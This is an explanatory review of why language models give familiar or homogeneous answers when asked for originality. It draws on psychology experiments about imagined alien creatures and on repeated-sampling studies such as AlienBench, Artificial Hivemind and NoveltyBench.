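# Why generative models fail to comply with requests for novelty or originality

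## What it means to comply with a request for originality

Generative models produce text, images or other material after training on very large collections of existing examples. People often ask them for something new, such as an unusual plot, a name no other company has, or a research idea. The answer is often familiar, and sometimes it looks odd but many other people have received it too. Whether either answer fails to comply depends on what the person meant by "original", because the word has several meanings and an answer can be original in one sense but not another.

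Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, put one such request to ten language models, the kind of generative model that writes text. The plain version asked for a creature that lives on an alien planet. Another version asked for a creature "as different from any Earth creature as possible". Someone holding the answer could check it in four ways:

- compare the creature with Earth animals and count the differences;
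- search the model's training data for the creature, or for the sentences that describe it;
- send the same request fifty times and compare the fifty creatures;
- if the user had added "no jellyfish", look for a jellyfish.

Suppose a model replies with a cloud of floating crystals that share one mind and feed on lightning. This creature is unlike any Earth animal, and it obeys the ban on jellyfish. It is probably not original compared with the training data, because science fiction has plenty of crystalline hive minds, even if no earlier author used these exact sentences. If forty of the fifty answers are crystal clouds, it is also not original compared with the rest, though a user who asks only once won't find that out. Now suppose the reply is a six-legged goat that sorts pebbles by taste. It closely resembles an Earth mammal, yet it may appear nowhere in the training data or the other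 forty-nine answers. Even the ban on jellyfish is ambiguous, because a reply could describe a translucent bell that trails stinging threads without using the word "jellyfish".

Novelty is how far a single output departs from a stated reference, such as Earth animals or the training data. Diversity is how much outputs differ from one another when the same request is repeated. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes sameness within one model from sameness across independently built models. A model's answers can vary and still match those of other models.

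Whether an idea counts as novel depends on what it is compared with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) summarises the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their maker and ideas that are new in history. Newton's calculus was new to Newton even if Leibniz had it first. For a language model, the closest equivalent of "new to its maker" is absence from the training data, which outsiders can check only for the few models whose developers publish that data. Boden also counts new combinations of old parts as creative. Pegasus is a standard example, but it scores very low on novelty when compared with Earth animals, because it is a horse with a bird's wings.

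### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. This drawing of tokens, called sampling, is why the same request can produce different answers.

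Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the model draws each token. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, after the words "It moves on six", a model might give "legs" a probability of 80%, "limbs" 15% and "wheels" 5%. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same. At 2 they become roughly 59%, 26% and 15%, and at 0.5 "legs" rises to 96%. Changing the temperature never makes a less likely token overtake a more likely one. A higher temperature also flattens the probabilities for every token in the answer, including the ones that hold a sentence together.

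Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text and does not reliably follow instructions. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models on creative tasks in *Beyond Memorization*, and put five worked examples before each task to show what they wanted. The second stage, post-training, uses sample instructions, human preferences or other rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Researchers suspect that this stage contributes to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers although many others would be valid.

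The word "original" in a prompt adds a few tokens that affect the probabilities of the tokens that follow. It can make unusual continuations more likely, but it does not make the model search its training data for what already exists. When fifty users send the same request in separate conversations, each answer is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Unless the software gives the model its earlier answers, nothing steers the fiftieth away from the first forty-nine.

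### Compliance as a difference

Before anyone adds an instruction to avoid the usual answers, a model already gives each possible answer some probability. Those starting probabilities are its prior. Compliance is the change in output that the request for originality causes, so measuring it takes two sets of samples:

compliance = average score with the request − average score on the same task without it

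A score for the finished output alone doesn't show how much the request for originality changed it. On a ten-point scale of departure from Earth animals, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen found that the model Ministral 3 averaged 6.88 without the request and 8.74 with it, while GPT-6 Luna averaged 2.16 and 8.82. The models' scores with the request were nearly the same, but the request raised GPT-6 Luna's score by more than three times as much. Measuring the difference between the two scores also has weaknesses. Ministral 3's score could rise by only about three points, and in a separate check, rewording a prompt shifted a model's score by a median of 1.21 points, so a small difference is weak evidence that the request had an effect.

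Under this definition, a model does not comply with a request for originality merely because its answers always vary, and a model that tells the same joke every time has not disobeyed a user who asked only for "a joke". Many experiments sample answers to ordinary requests that never mention originality, so they measure the model's default distribution of answers but not how much a request for originality would change it.

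The score in the formula can measure novelty or diversity, and one can rise while the other falls. If fifty plain requests produce twenty lizards, twenty insects and ten octopuses, and fifty requests for something unlike Earth life produce fifty crystal clouds, novelty has risen but diversity has fallen sharply. For a ban, the relevant score is how often the forbidden thing appears. If a model would have described a jellyfish in only one answer out of fifty without the ban, the absence of a jellyfish from one answer under the ban is almost no evidence that the model obeyed.

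### Quality, and tasks that call for one answer

Random text passes most tests of newness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a meaningless string of letters as the standard example of something new but worthless, and quotes Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". Psychologists therefore usually define a creative product as both new and valuable, where "valuable" can mean useful, effective or appropriate to the task. Some philosophers reject the second condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims too quickly to torture them. A test of compliance does not need to settle this dispute over the meaning of "creative", because someone who asks for an original creature is still asking for a creature.

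Padmakumar and colleagues built the quality condition into their measure, which they call "novelty". For each output, they took the harmonic mean, 2*oq*/(*o* + *q*), of the share of its word sequences that do not occur in the training data, *o*, and a quality score between 0 and 1, *q*. The harmonic mean stays low when either part is low. An output with *o* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 gets 0.18, where an ordinary average would give it 0.5. When they raised the temperature of a base model from 0.5 to 2.0, the share of unseen sequences kept rising, but the combined score rose and then fell as the text stopped making sense.

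Some requests also leave no room for variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) sorts tasks into eight types according to what counts as a meaningful difference between two answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, so a model that always names the same country leaves out variety that the task allows. A mathematics problem has a single result, but solutions can use different strategies, and two riddles should differ in more than wording. A single request can also require both consistency and variety. Dhingra gives the example of a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts and safe dosages should stay the same in every answer, but the range of treatments offered should be wide. Low diversity is therefore a fault only when the task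 calls for variety, and an average over mixed tasks can be misleading.

### What the main measures capture and miss

The usual way to check a text against training data is to look for word sequences that never occur in that data. The result depends largely on the length of the sequences. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 2% to 3% of the two-word sequences from the models tested were new, whereas sequences longer than six words almost always were. Padmakumar and colleagues used sequences of four to six words for this reason. A deeper problem is that new wording is not the same as a new idea. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers judged expressions from human and machine prose. Unusual sequences raised the odds of a favourable judgement, but the writers did not consider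 about 91% of the most unusual quarter creative. They did admire "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of ordinary sequences. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related score based on overlap with web text. The score separated human stories from machine stories, but it was nearly the same for conventional and unconventional solutions to practical problems.

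Researchers commonly measure diversity as the average embedding distance between all pairs of outputs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar content should lie close together. This measure captures more than wording, but it can also be affected by features unrelated to content, such as length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. With one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. The rise was even larger with a second model, while similarity stayed nearly flat with a third. If a request for originality makes answers longer, then, diversity measured with some embedding models could appear to fall when it hasn't.

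A single average also combines separate aspects of diversity. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, divide diversity into variety (how many kinds of creature there are), balance (how evenly the answers are spread over them) and disparity (how unlike the kinds are). They tested 21 measures on data that varied one of these at a time, and several beat average pairwise distance on all three. The problem is worse in mathematics, where *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that neither embedding distance nor word-sequence measures reliably detect whether two solutions take different approaches. Embedding distance works better on everyday tasks. Jain and colleagues asked people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different, and embedding distance correlated with their judgments at about 0.8, compared with about 0.65 for a comparison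 of vocabulary.

**Feature checklists.** Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen list ten features of an animal, including symmetry, locomotion and metabolism, and count those that differ in kind from the Earth norm. Having six legs doesn't score a point, because walking on legs is normal on Earth, but rolling does. The checklist shows which parts of an idea are borrowed. The "lanternback", a creature from GPT-6 Astra, scores only 2.67 out of 10 because it is a horse-sized grazing animal with six legs. It still seems thoroughly strange, since it has glass plates along its spine that light up in sequence when it runs. One weakness of the method is that any feature the description leaves out counts as Earth-like, so longer answers tend to score higher. The count also doesn't measure quality or distinguish a newly imagined creature from one remembered from a novel.

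**Human and model judges.** People can weigh newness and quality together, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. The evidence on how well this works conflicts. Saakyan and colleagues found that a model's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than a word-sequence measure did. Lu and colleagues found that a judge model was consistent in only 40% of cases when it assessed the same item three times. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 human and 100 machine stories. Human readers saw no significant difference in creativity between the two groups, while the judge model gave every machine story full marks for both creativity and originality, which left no room for its scores to rise if a model were asked to be more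 original.

How reliably models judge answers seems to depend largely on how narrow the question is. When Jain and colleagues told judge models what would count as a difference for each type of task, and asked only whether two answers differed, the models' agreement with people reached 0.90 to 0.94, though on only 105 pairs of answers. The three models that filled in the alien checklist also answered narrow questions, and they agreed closely with one another. No human marked the same creatures, so any errors the models share would go undetected.

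## Laboratory experiments on people told to be original

The alien-creature request in AlienBench closely resembles a task psychologists have given people for more than thirty years. AlienBench has a human sample, but the older experiments also varied the instructions, examples and wording to find out why people's inventions stay close to what they already know. They also provide a baseline for models that put eyes and legs on an alien, since most people do the same.

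In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward reported five experiments in which he asked people to imagine animals that might live on another planet. *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) reports that the designs uniformly had bilateral symmetry (a left half that mirrors the right), sense organs, and limbs for moving or handling things. The same features appeared in the third experiment, even though Ward told people to use their wildest imagination and not to worry about whether anyone would find the animal believable. He also found them in creatures invented by science-fiction writers. Known animals influenced the details too. People relied more on birds when Ward specified that a creature had feathers, and more on fish when he specified scales.

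Ward called this tendency structured imagination: people build imagined things from the typical features of known ones. The drawings could still include something new, but people rarely borrowed from outside the animal kingdom, although nothing in the task prevented it. When Marsh and two co-workers catalogued every feature of such drawings in 1996, they found that most creatures could move but very few used a propeller or jet propulsion.

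A stronger request made some difference. Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, gave one group no special instructions and asked another for creatures as wildly different from Earth animals as they could make them. Both groups were highly and equally likely to draw symmetrical creatures with standard senses and limbs, but the second group included significantly more unusual variations, especially in the number of sense organs and limbs. Whether the second group complied therefore depends on the measure, since the instruction did not affect whether creatures had eyes but did make an unusual number of eyes, such as five, more likely.

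### The path of least resistance

Ward's explanation is the path-of-least-resistance model. Someone inventing an animal first thinks of a known one, such as a dog, then transfers its properties to the new creature and changes a few of them. The person could instead start from a general principle, such as living things' need to take in energy, but that is harder. If the model is right, the animals that come to mind most readily should also be the most common starting points.

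Ward and four colleagues tested this prediction in 2002. They asked 30 students to write down the first 20 animals they could think of. Another 71 students imagined a planet very different from Earth, drew one of its animals, and then wrote down anything that had influenced them. The researchers took the drawings away before the students listed their influences, so that nobody would name an animal just because the drawing resembled it. Even so, 45 of the 71 (63%) named at least one specific Earth animal. Of the creatures drawn, 99% had a standard sense organ, 97% had a standard limb, and 91% were symmetrical.

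The researchers measured how readily each animal came to mind in several ways. One measure combined how many people listed the animal with how early they listed it:

readiness = number of people who listed the animal ÷ its average position in their lists

An animal that 20 people listed, at an average position of fourth, would score 5. The researchers compared this score with the number of inventors who named the animal as a source. Across 150 animals the correlation was 0.53, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Humans were an exception, because only one person in 30 listed "human" as an animal, but 12 of the 71 inventors based their creature on a human, more than on any other species. Without humans the correlation rose to 0.72. The same procedure gave correlations of 0.77 for imaginary tools, and 0.93 for imaginary fruit when people had no special instructions.

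How readily an animal comes to mind is different from how typical it is. Other students rated the animals for typicality, familiarity, likeability and three other qualities. Typicality had almost no correlation with use as a source (−0.01), while how readily an animal came to mind still had a correlation of 0.60 after the researchers controlled for all six ratings. Among animals that came to mind equally readily, people were even slightly more likely to use the less typical ones. Ward's team speculated that people may screen out a few of the most obvious candidates.

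The experiment on tools tested whether an awkward requirement would push people away from familiar starting points. The researchers told 69 of 135 inventors that the tool's user had no arms, legs or similar limbs. These inventors named Earth tools as sources about as often as the rest did (72% against 64%), but adapted them instead of abandoning them. Of their designs, 23% had a handle, compared with 73% in the other group, and 39% had a mouthpiece, compared with 1%. Nobody had asked the inventors to avoid Earth tools, so this experiment tests a practical constraint more than a request for originality.

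The experiment on fruit did include such a request. The researchers gave 103 of the 203 students no special instructions, told 50 to be as creative as they could, and told the other 50 to imagine as freely as possible, without limiting themselves to the kinds of fruit that grow on Earth. Two raters scored the results for originality on a seven-point scale.

| Instruction | Named a real fruit or similar plant as a source | Average originality (1–7) | Correlation between readiness and use |
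|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 2.57 | 0.93 |
| Be as creative as you can | 62% | 3.12 | 0.84 |
| Don't feel bound by Earth fruit | 48% | 3.16 | 0.70 |

Compliance was therefore real but modest, with originality rising by a little over half a point. "Be creative" (middle row) raised originality almost as much as the longer instruction did, but made no significant difference to how many people started from a real fruit. These students probably still began with an apple or an orange and then altered it more. People who named no real fruit scored 3.40 on average, compared with 2.50 for those who did. That gap is larger than the effect of either instruction, although it may partly reflect differences between the people, since they chose their own approach.

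One result of the animal experiment does not fit the model neatly. People who named no specific Earth animal as a source were just as likely to draw senses, limbs and a symmetrical body as people who did. Copying a specific animal therefore can't fully explain those features, unless many people forgot or didn't notice what they had copied. Eyes and legs may be part of what the word "animal" means to most people.

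These experiments measured how far inventions departed from the familiar. They did not directly measure diversity, but the published counts give some idea of it. The most common source was a human for the creatures, a hammer for the tools and an apple for the fruit, each named by about 17% of the inventors. People's starting points were therefore predictable on average, but a large majority of people did not share the most common one.

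### Examples that people try to avoid

In the experiments so far, people drew their starting points from memory. Other researchers gave participants examples, which shows more directly whether an example causes the resemblance. Jansson and Smith did this with designers in 1991, and their work led to research on design fixation, in which designers stay close to known solutions when the task calls for different ones. According to a later engineering paper, *Design Fixation*, the participants were final-year undergraduates and practising mechanical engineers, and the problems included a bicycle rack and a measuring device for blind cooks. One group also received a drawing of a possible solution, supposedly to show the required format.

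People who had seen a sample drawing included its features in their own designs more often than people who had not. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, note that this happened even when the features were unsuitable or the instructions explicitly ruled them out. Designers also copied omissions. When the sample measuring cup lacked an overflow device, people who had seen it tended to leave the device out too.

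Not every example has this effect. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* describes repeat experiments in which Purcell and co-workers found fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own field. In one comparison, mechanical engineers became fixated on the examples but industrial designers did not. Some of the copying may happen simply because a designer who has seen one workable bicycle rack has trouble thinking of another that works.

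Smith and colleagues removed that difficulty by choosing a task with no practical problem to solve. Students had 20 minutes to invent as many new creatures as they could for an uninhabited planet. Some first spent 90 seconds looking at three sample creatures, each with four legs, two antennae and a tail. On average, each of these three features appeared in 24% of the creatures drawn by students who had seen the samples, compared with 11% for students who had not. In a second experiment, a gap of 23 minutes between the samples and the drawing task did not significantly weaken the effect.

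The third experiment tested whether people could avoid copying the samples if they tried. Smith and colleagues divided 80 students into four equal groups. One group saw no samples, and another saw the samples with the ordinary instructions. The researchers warned a third group that such examples restrict creativity, and asked for ideas "as different as possible from the examples given". They asked the fourth group for ideas like the samples. The shares of creatures with each feature were as follows.

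| Group | Antennae | Tail | Four legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No samples | 20% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Samples, ordinary instructions | 21% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Samples, "as different as possible" | 23% | 53% | 22% | 33% |
| Samples, "like these" | 31% | 62% | 39% | 44% |

The request to be different did not reduce the resemblance. The average was higher than under the ordinary instructions, although the increase was not statistically significant. The last row makes it less likely that students had assumed all along that the researchers wanted copies. If they had, an open invitation to copy should have changed little, but it changed a lot.

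The result is less solid than its frequent citation might suggest. Each group had only 20 people, and even the difference between the first two rows fell short of the usual threshold for significance. Tails account for most of the effect in the third row, while the use of antennae barely changed. The students also had to avoid copying samples they could no longer see, and no one had told them which features the samples shared. A student who only vaguely remembered the three creatures might not have realised that drawing a tail would count as copying.

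Marsh and colleagues dealt with several of these weaknesses in four experiments with 332 participants. They told students that a computer program was inventing new words for everyday things and that they wanted some words invented by humans as well. For each category, such as fruit, students in the main condition saw six made-up words that followed the same pattern. The fruit words all had one syllable, had three letters and ended in D. The researchers then asked the students to invent words for two more fruits without copying or using any aspect of the examples.

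In the first experiment, the new words matched a given feature of the pattern 37% of the time. Some matches happen by chance, since many short words have one syllable. Students who had seen no examples matched 16% of the time, and another group, who saw the same made-up words shuffled among the categories so that no category had a pattern, matched 18% of the time. People had evidently learned the pattern and reproduced it despite their instructions.

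In the third experiment, some students could see the examples on the screen while they worked. They could have looked up to check what to avoid, but their words matched the pattern 29% of the time, compared with 28% when the examples were out of sight. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone to state the number of letters, the number of syllables and the ending for each category. Students who had kept the examples in view got 53% of these right, and the others 43%. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, because the instructions told students to guess when unsure. The comparison between the groups is stronger evidence than these scores, because the students who could see the examples knew the forbidden features better but copied no less.

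Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that their effects were not large. The figure was 21% for students who saw all six categories before inventing anything and 17% for students who saw no examples. The researchers had deliberately chosen meaningless words, which people forget quickly, so meaningful examples could plausibly produce larger effects.

Their last experiment used such material. Students invented names for pastas, painkillers and chemical elements, categories in which real names share endings (many pastas end in "i" or "a"). Without any examples, 17% of the invented names had the usual ending for their category. When students were reminded of six real names and told not to copy them, the share was 33%. Students who instead saw examples with unfamiliar endings used the usual ones in only 11% of names. Examples can evidently lead people away from familiar features as well as towards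 them, though people then tend to reproduce features of the examples.

### Copying without noticing

People can also repeat a whole idea and believe it is new, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. Marsh and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which small groups suggested ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to give four ideas per topic that nobody had suggested in the first session. About 20% of these ideas had been suggested in that session.

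The researchers then gave the participants a list that mixed old ideas with new ones and asked which were their own, which came from someone else and which were new. They mistook another person's idea for a new one at rates ranging from under 1% to a few percent. They remembered enough to avoid copying but did not use that knowledge while they were inventing.

Marsh and colleagues explain this as a failure of source monitoring, which is keeping track of where a thought came from. Inventing something takes up a person's attention, leaving little for checking whether each part is new. If they are right, people should copy less when something makes them check. There is some support for this, since copying fell significantly in one version with stricter instructions, although a good deal remained.

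Completely unfamiliar material may be an exception. Tenpenny and three co-workers had people take turns with an experimenter inventing words for an extraterrestrial language. The participants did not later repeat whole words they had heard. This is compatible with the results of Marsh and colleagues, whose students also copied regularities rather than entire words. The 20% figure therefore applies to one kind of task, with familiar topics and sensible suggestions, and isn't a general rate of copying in human ideas.

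### Instructions that help

Instructions to be original seem weak in the experiments on creatures, but they appear more effective in the much larger literature on divergent-thinking tests. In these tests, people answer open-ended questions, such as how many uses they can find for a common object. Researchers usually score fluency (the number of answers), flexibility (the number of different categories among them) and originality, often by how uncommon the answers are. The usual instruction is only to give as many ideas as possible, so researchers can add "be creative" and measure what changes.

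Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*, combined 165 effects from 38 studies. Explicit instructions to be creative raised originality scores but did not significantly change fluency or flexibility. The effect on originality was larger in non-college samples and when people had no time limit. The time limit is relevant to the alien drawings of Smith and colleagues, whose students were told to draw as many creatures as they could in 20 minutes.

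The word used in the request seems to matter. Acar, Runco and Park (2020), in *What should people be told when they take a divergent thinking test?*, analysed 204 effects from 31 studies that compared the usual request for many ideas with other instructions. Adding a request for creativity improved performance by 0.243 standard deviations, about a quarter of the typical spread between people, and adding a request for quality improved it by 0.271. A request for originality did not reliably change performance, and its estimated effect was slightly negative, at −0.159.

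The two reviews seem to disagree about whether asking for originality works. Said-Metwaly and colleagues group "creative", "original", "unusual", "clever" and similar words together, so their average cannot show the effect of "original" alone. The reviews may also measure different things. Acar and colleagues report an effect on overall test performance, which can include the number of ideas as well as their quality. In the experiment in *Ready, Set, Create*, people produced better but fewer answers when told to be creative than when told to list as many ideas as possible. If a request for originality leads people to discard more ideas, a score that rewards quantity could stay level or fall while the remaining ideas improve. Neither review shows whether this explains the difference.

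Telling people how to be original may help more than simply asking them to be. In *Explicit Instructions to Be Creative and Original*, Runco, Illies and Reiter-Palmon compared instructions given to 211 college students. Instructions that described a procedure had a more robust effect than those that described only the concept, especially when the researchers scored the answers for originality.

The path-of-least-resistance model suggests one such procedure, which is to start from an abstract description instead of a known animal. Hao (2010), in *The Effects of Domain Knowledge and Instructional Manipulation on Creative Idea Generation*, tested this with 276 students in Shanghai, who each invented an alien animal and a new sport. Hao told some students to think of specific Earth animals and existing sports. Others were told to think about what living things have in common, such as sensory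 receptors and organs for taking in food, and what sports have in common, such as rules and equipment. The rest received no advice. The abstract instruction led to the most original creations, in line with a 2004 study by Ward, Patterson and Sifonis.

When Hao gave students no advice, their knowledge of the subject affected how they worked. For the alien animal, 46% of biology students used an abstract strategy, compared with 25% of social science students and 13% of sports students. For the new sport, the pattern reversed, and sports students used abstract strategies most, at 30%. Knowing a lot about animals therefore did not limit people to familiar examples. However, telling knowledgeable students to use specific examples did hold them back. These results suggest that knowing a lot does not by itself limit imagination, and that how people use their knowledge matters more.

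### Whether the task itself cues familiar answers

*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* questions whether these tasks test imagination fairly, objecting that the instructions themselves bring known examples to mind. Ward asked for an "animal", and something that can't sense or move might not count as one. Smith and colleagues asked people to picture a planet "just like Earth", where a four-legged creature with a tail would be plausible.

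A small repeat of Ward's task shows how a prompt's wording can influence the results. Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, collected 25 complete answers from students in an English writing class in Japan. Eyes appeared on 88% of the creatures and legs on 72%, which Birdsell treats as confirmation of structured imagination. But the prompt had asked students to describe the creature's "sensory-organs, and appendages", so anyone who left these out would not have fully answered the question. The body shapes are better evidence, because the prompt did not specify them. Only 20% were unusual, and some of those, such as a chocolate bar with eyes, arms and legs, still had familiar parts.

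Ward and Sifonis had already partly tested the objection. Their 105 students included a third group, who were asked to imagine and describe things that might live on another planet. The instructions did not at first ask for drawings or limit the students to animals. This group was significantly more likely to invent creatures without standard senses and limbs, but 75% still produced creatures that had them. The word "animal" therefore explains some of the conformity but leaves a large part unexplained. AlienBench asks models for a "creature", which is only a little broader than "animal", so some of the eyes and legs in their answers may also come from the request.

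*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* removes familiar categories altogether. Participants saw a set of abstract shapes that supposedly belonged together, then made another member of the set. The researchers expected an odd shape in the set to encourage more imaginative answers, but it did not. People who had to explain their thinking before and during the task gave significantly more imaginative answers. Explaining may have slowed them down enough to consider something other than their first idea, which would fit Ward's model, though the experiment did not test this directly.

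### Trying not to think of something

Unlike a general request for originality, a ban names the thing to avoid, so "no jellyfish" makes the reader think of a jellyfish. The best-known experiments on this problem began in 1987, when the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues studied what happens when people try not to think of a white bear. The experiments were about thought rather than invention, so their link to creative tasks is indirect.

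In a common version of the experiment, one group tries to suppress a thought while another concentrates on it, and then both groups concentrate on it. Researchers count how often the thought occurs, usually by having people make a mark each time, or use timed word tasks to see how easily it comes to mind. The first group may have the thought more often while suppressing it than the second group does while concentrating on it, which Wegner called immediate enhancement. The thought may also come back more strongly afterwards, which is the rebound effect.

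Wegner proposed that suppression involves two mental processes. One is a deliberate, effortful search for something else to think about. The other is automatic monitoring for the unwanted thought, which therefore stays sensitive to it. Suppression should mostly succeed as long as the search has enough attention. If something else uses up that attention, the monitoring continues and the thought gets through. The rebound has a separate explanation. A person who looks at a computer to avoid thinking of a bear links the two, so the computer later becomes a reminder of the bear.

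*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 83 effects from 31 studies. When people had no other task, the thought was less frequent or less accessible among those suppressing it than among those concentrating on it, by 1.38 standard deviations. With an additional burden, such as remembering a string of digits or working under time pressure, the difference reversed, and the suppressing group scored 0.34 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.61). Wegner's theory predicts this reversal, but studies with a burden also tended to use indirect measures instead of people's own counts, so the choice of measure may account for some of it.

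The evidence for a rebound is weaker than its fame suggests. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate effect that varied with the thought and how researchers measured the rebound. Wang and colleagues found an average rebound of 0.19 standard deviations. After they corrected for small studies' tendency to report large effects, the result was no longer distinguishable from zero, but they caution that the correction is unreliable when studies differ this much. Wegner's explanation depends on human attention and memory, so a rebound in language models would need its own evidence.

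The choice of comparison group also limits what can be concluded about bans from these numbers. Wang and colleagues included only studies in which the comparison group concentrated on the thought, and left out those in which it could think about anything. People who try to avoid thinking of white bears would be expected to think of them less than people who try to picture one. Measuring compliance with a ban requires a comparison with people who have heard nothing about bears.

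## Repeated-sampling studies of what models produce by default

When Ward and four colleagues asked people to imagine creatures, tools or fruit, about 17% based their inventions on the most common source, such as a hammer for the tools. Researchers test whether language models' answers cluster in a similar way by sending the same open-ended prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and measuring how alike the answers are. They can sample one model to see how much it repeats itself, or many to see whether different models tend to give the same answers.

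Most prompts in these studies, such as "Name a tree", do not ask for originality, so the answers show what a model produces by default, not whether it would comply with a request to be original.

In the 2010s, before today's language models, researchers used the term mode collapse for image generators that produced only a few kinds of picture after training on a varied collection. A mode is the most common value in a set of data. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) credits a writer known as Janus with the earliest account of mode collapse in language models trained on human feedback. The word "collapse" implies that the outputs were once more varied, and showing this requires comparing the finished model with its base model.

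### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 queries that people had sent to a chatbot. They found that 26,070 were open-ended, with many acceptable answers. About 58% of these asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming or ideas.

The researchers then chose 100 representative queries and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They set the temperature to 1 and top-p to 0.9, which removes the rarest continuations by limiting each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

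One study compared answers by calculating the similarity of their embeddings, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. When a single model answered one query 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both replied "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

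The study's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of all 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. Most answers fell into a large cluster around "time is a river", and others formed a smaller cluster around time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They repeated the test with 15 newer models and found that a two-dimensional plot kept at most 41% of the variation between answers. To avoid embeddings, they then had a language model record what each answer compared time to. They did the same for 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original project. An answer could contain several comparisons, so the shares below can add up to more than 100%.

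| Answers | River | Second most common | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 from 15 newer models | 80.5% | Sculptor, 18.4% | 13.6% |
| 2,150 from the original project | 90.2% | Thief, 4.5% | 3.3% |

The weaver cluster was therefore much less important than the plot suggested, but the answers were extremely concentrated on rivers. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, food and the internet, so it shows more repetition than most of them. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea made up about 48% of the answers that could be classified.

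Schaeffer and colleagues' other main objection concerns the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with one reference point, the similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to different queries. But any two sensible answers to the same query will share a topic and some vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same query with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but a similarity of 0.75 between two models' answers may reflect little more than the query they share.

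Neither study shows whether people would do better. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, so a group of people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

### Counting distinct answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, did collect human answers, and they counted distinct answers instead of scoring similarity. They treated two answers as different only if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other. A story retold with new character names would not count as a second answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model to apply it. The model agreed with the human labels on 79% of 100 further pairs (an appendix gives 71%), so small differences in the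 counts below may not mean much.

They sent 1,100 prompts to 20 models, ten times each at a temperature of 1. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves and took the other 1,000 from real conversations. They also calculated a score that combines variety with quality:

utility = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*¹⁰) × the sum, over the ten answers, of *p*^(*i*−1) × quality of answer *i*

Another model rates the quality of each answer from 1 to 10, and any answer that repeats an earlier one counts as zero. The value *p*, set at 0.8, is the assumed chance that a user who has read one answer will ask for another, so later answers count for less. Ten different answers rated 8 would score 8, while a single answer of the same quality given ten times would score about 1.8.

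| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

Smaller models within a family often gave more varied answers than larger ones. The smallest Llama model produced more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o but had lower utility, which suggests that many of its extra answers were poor. But Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all 20 models.

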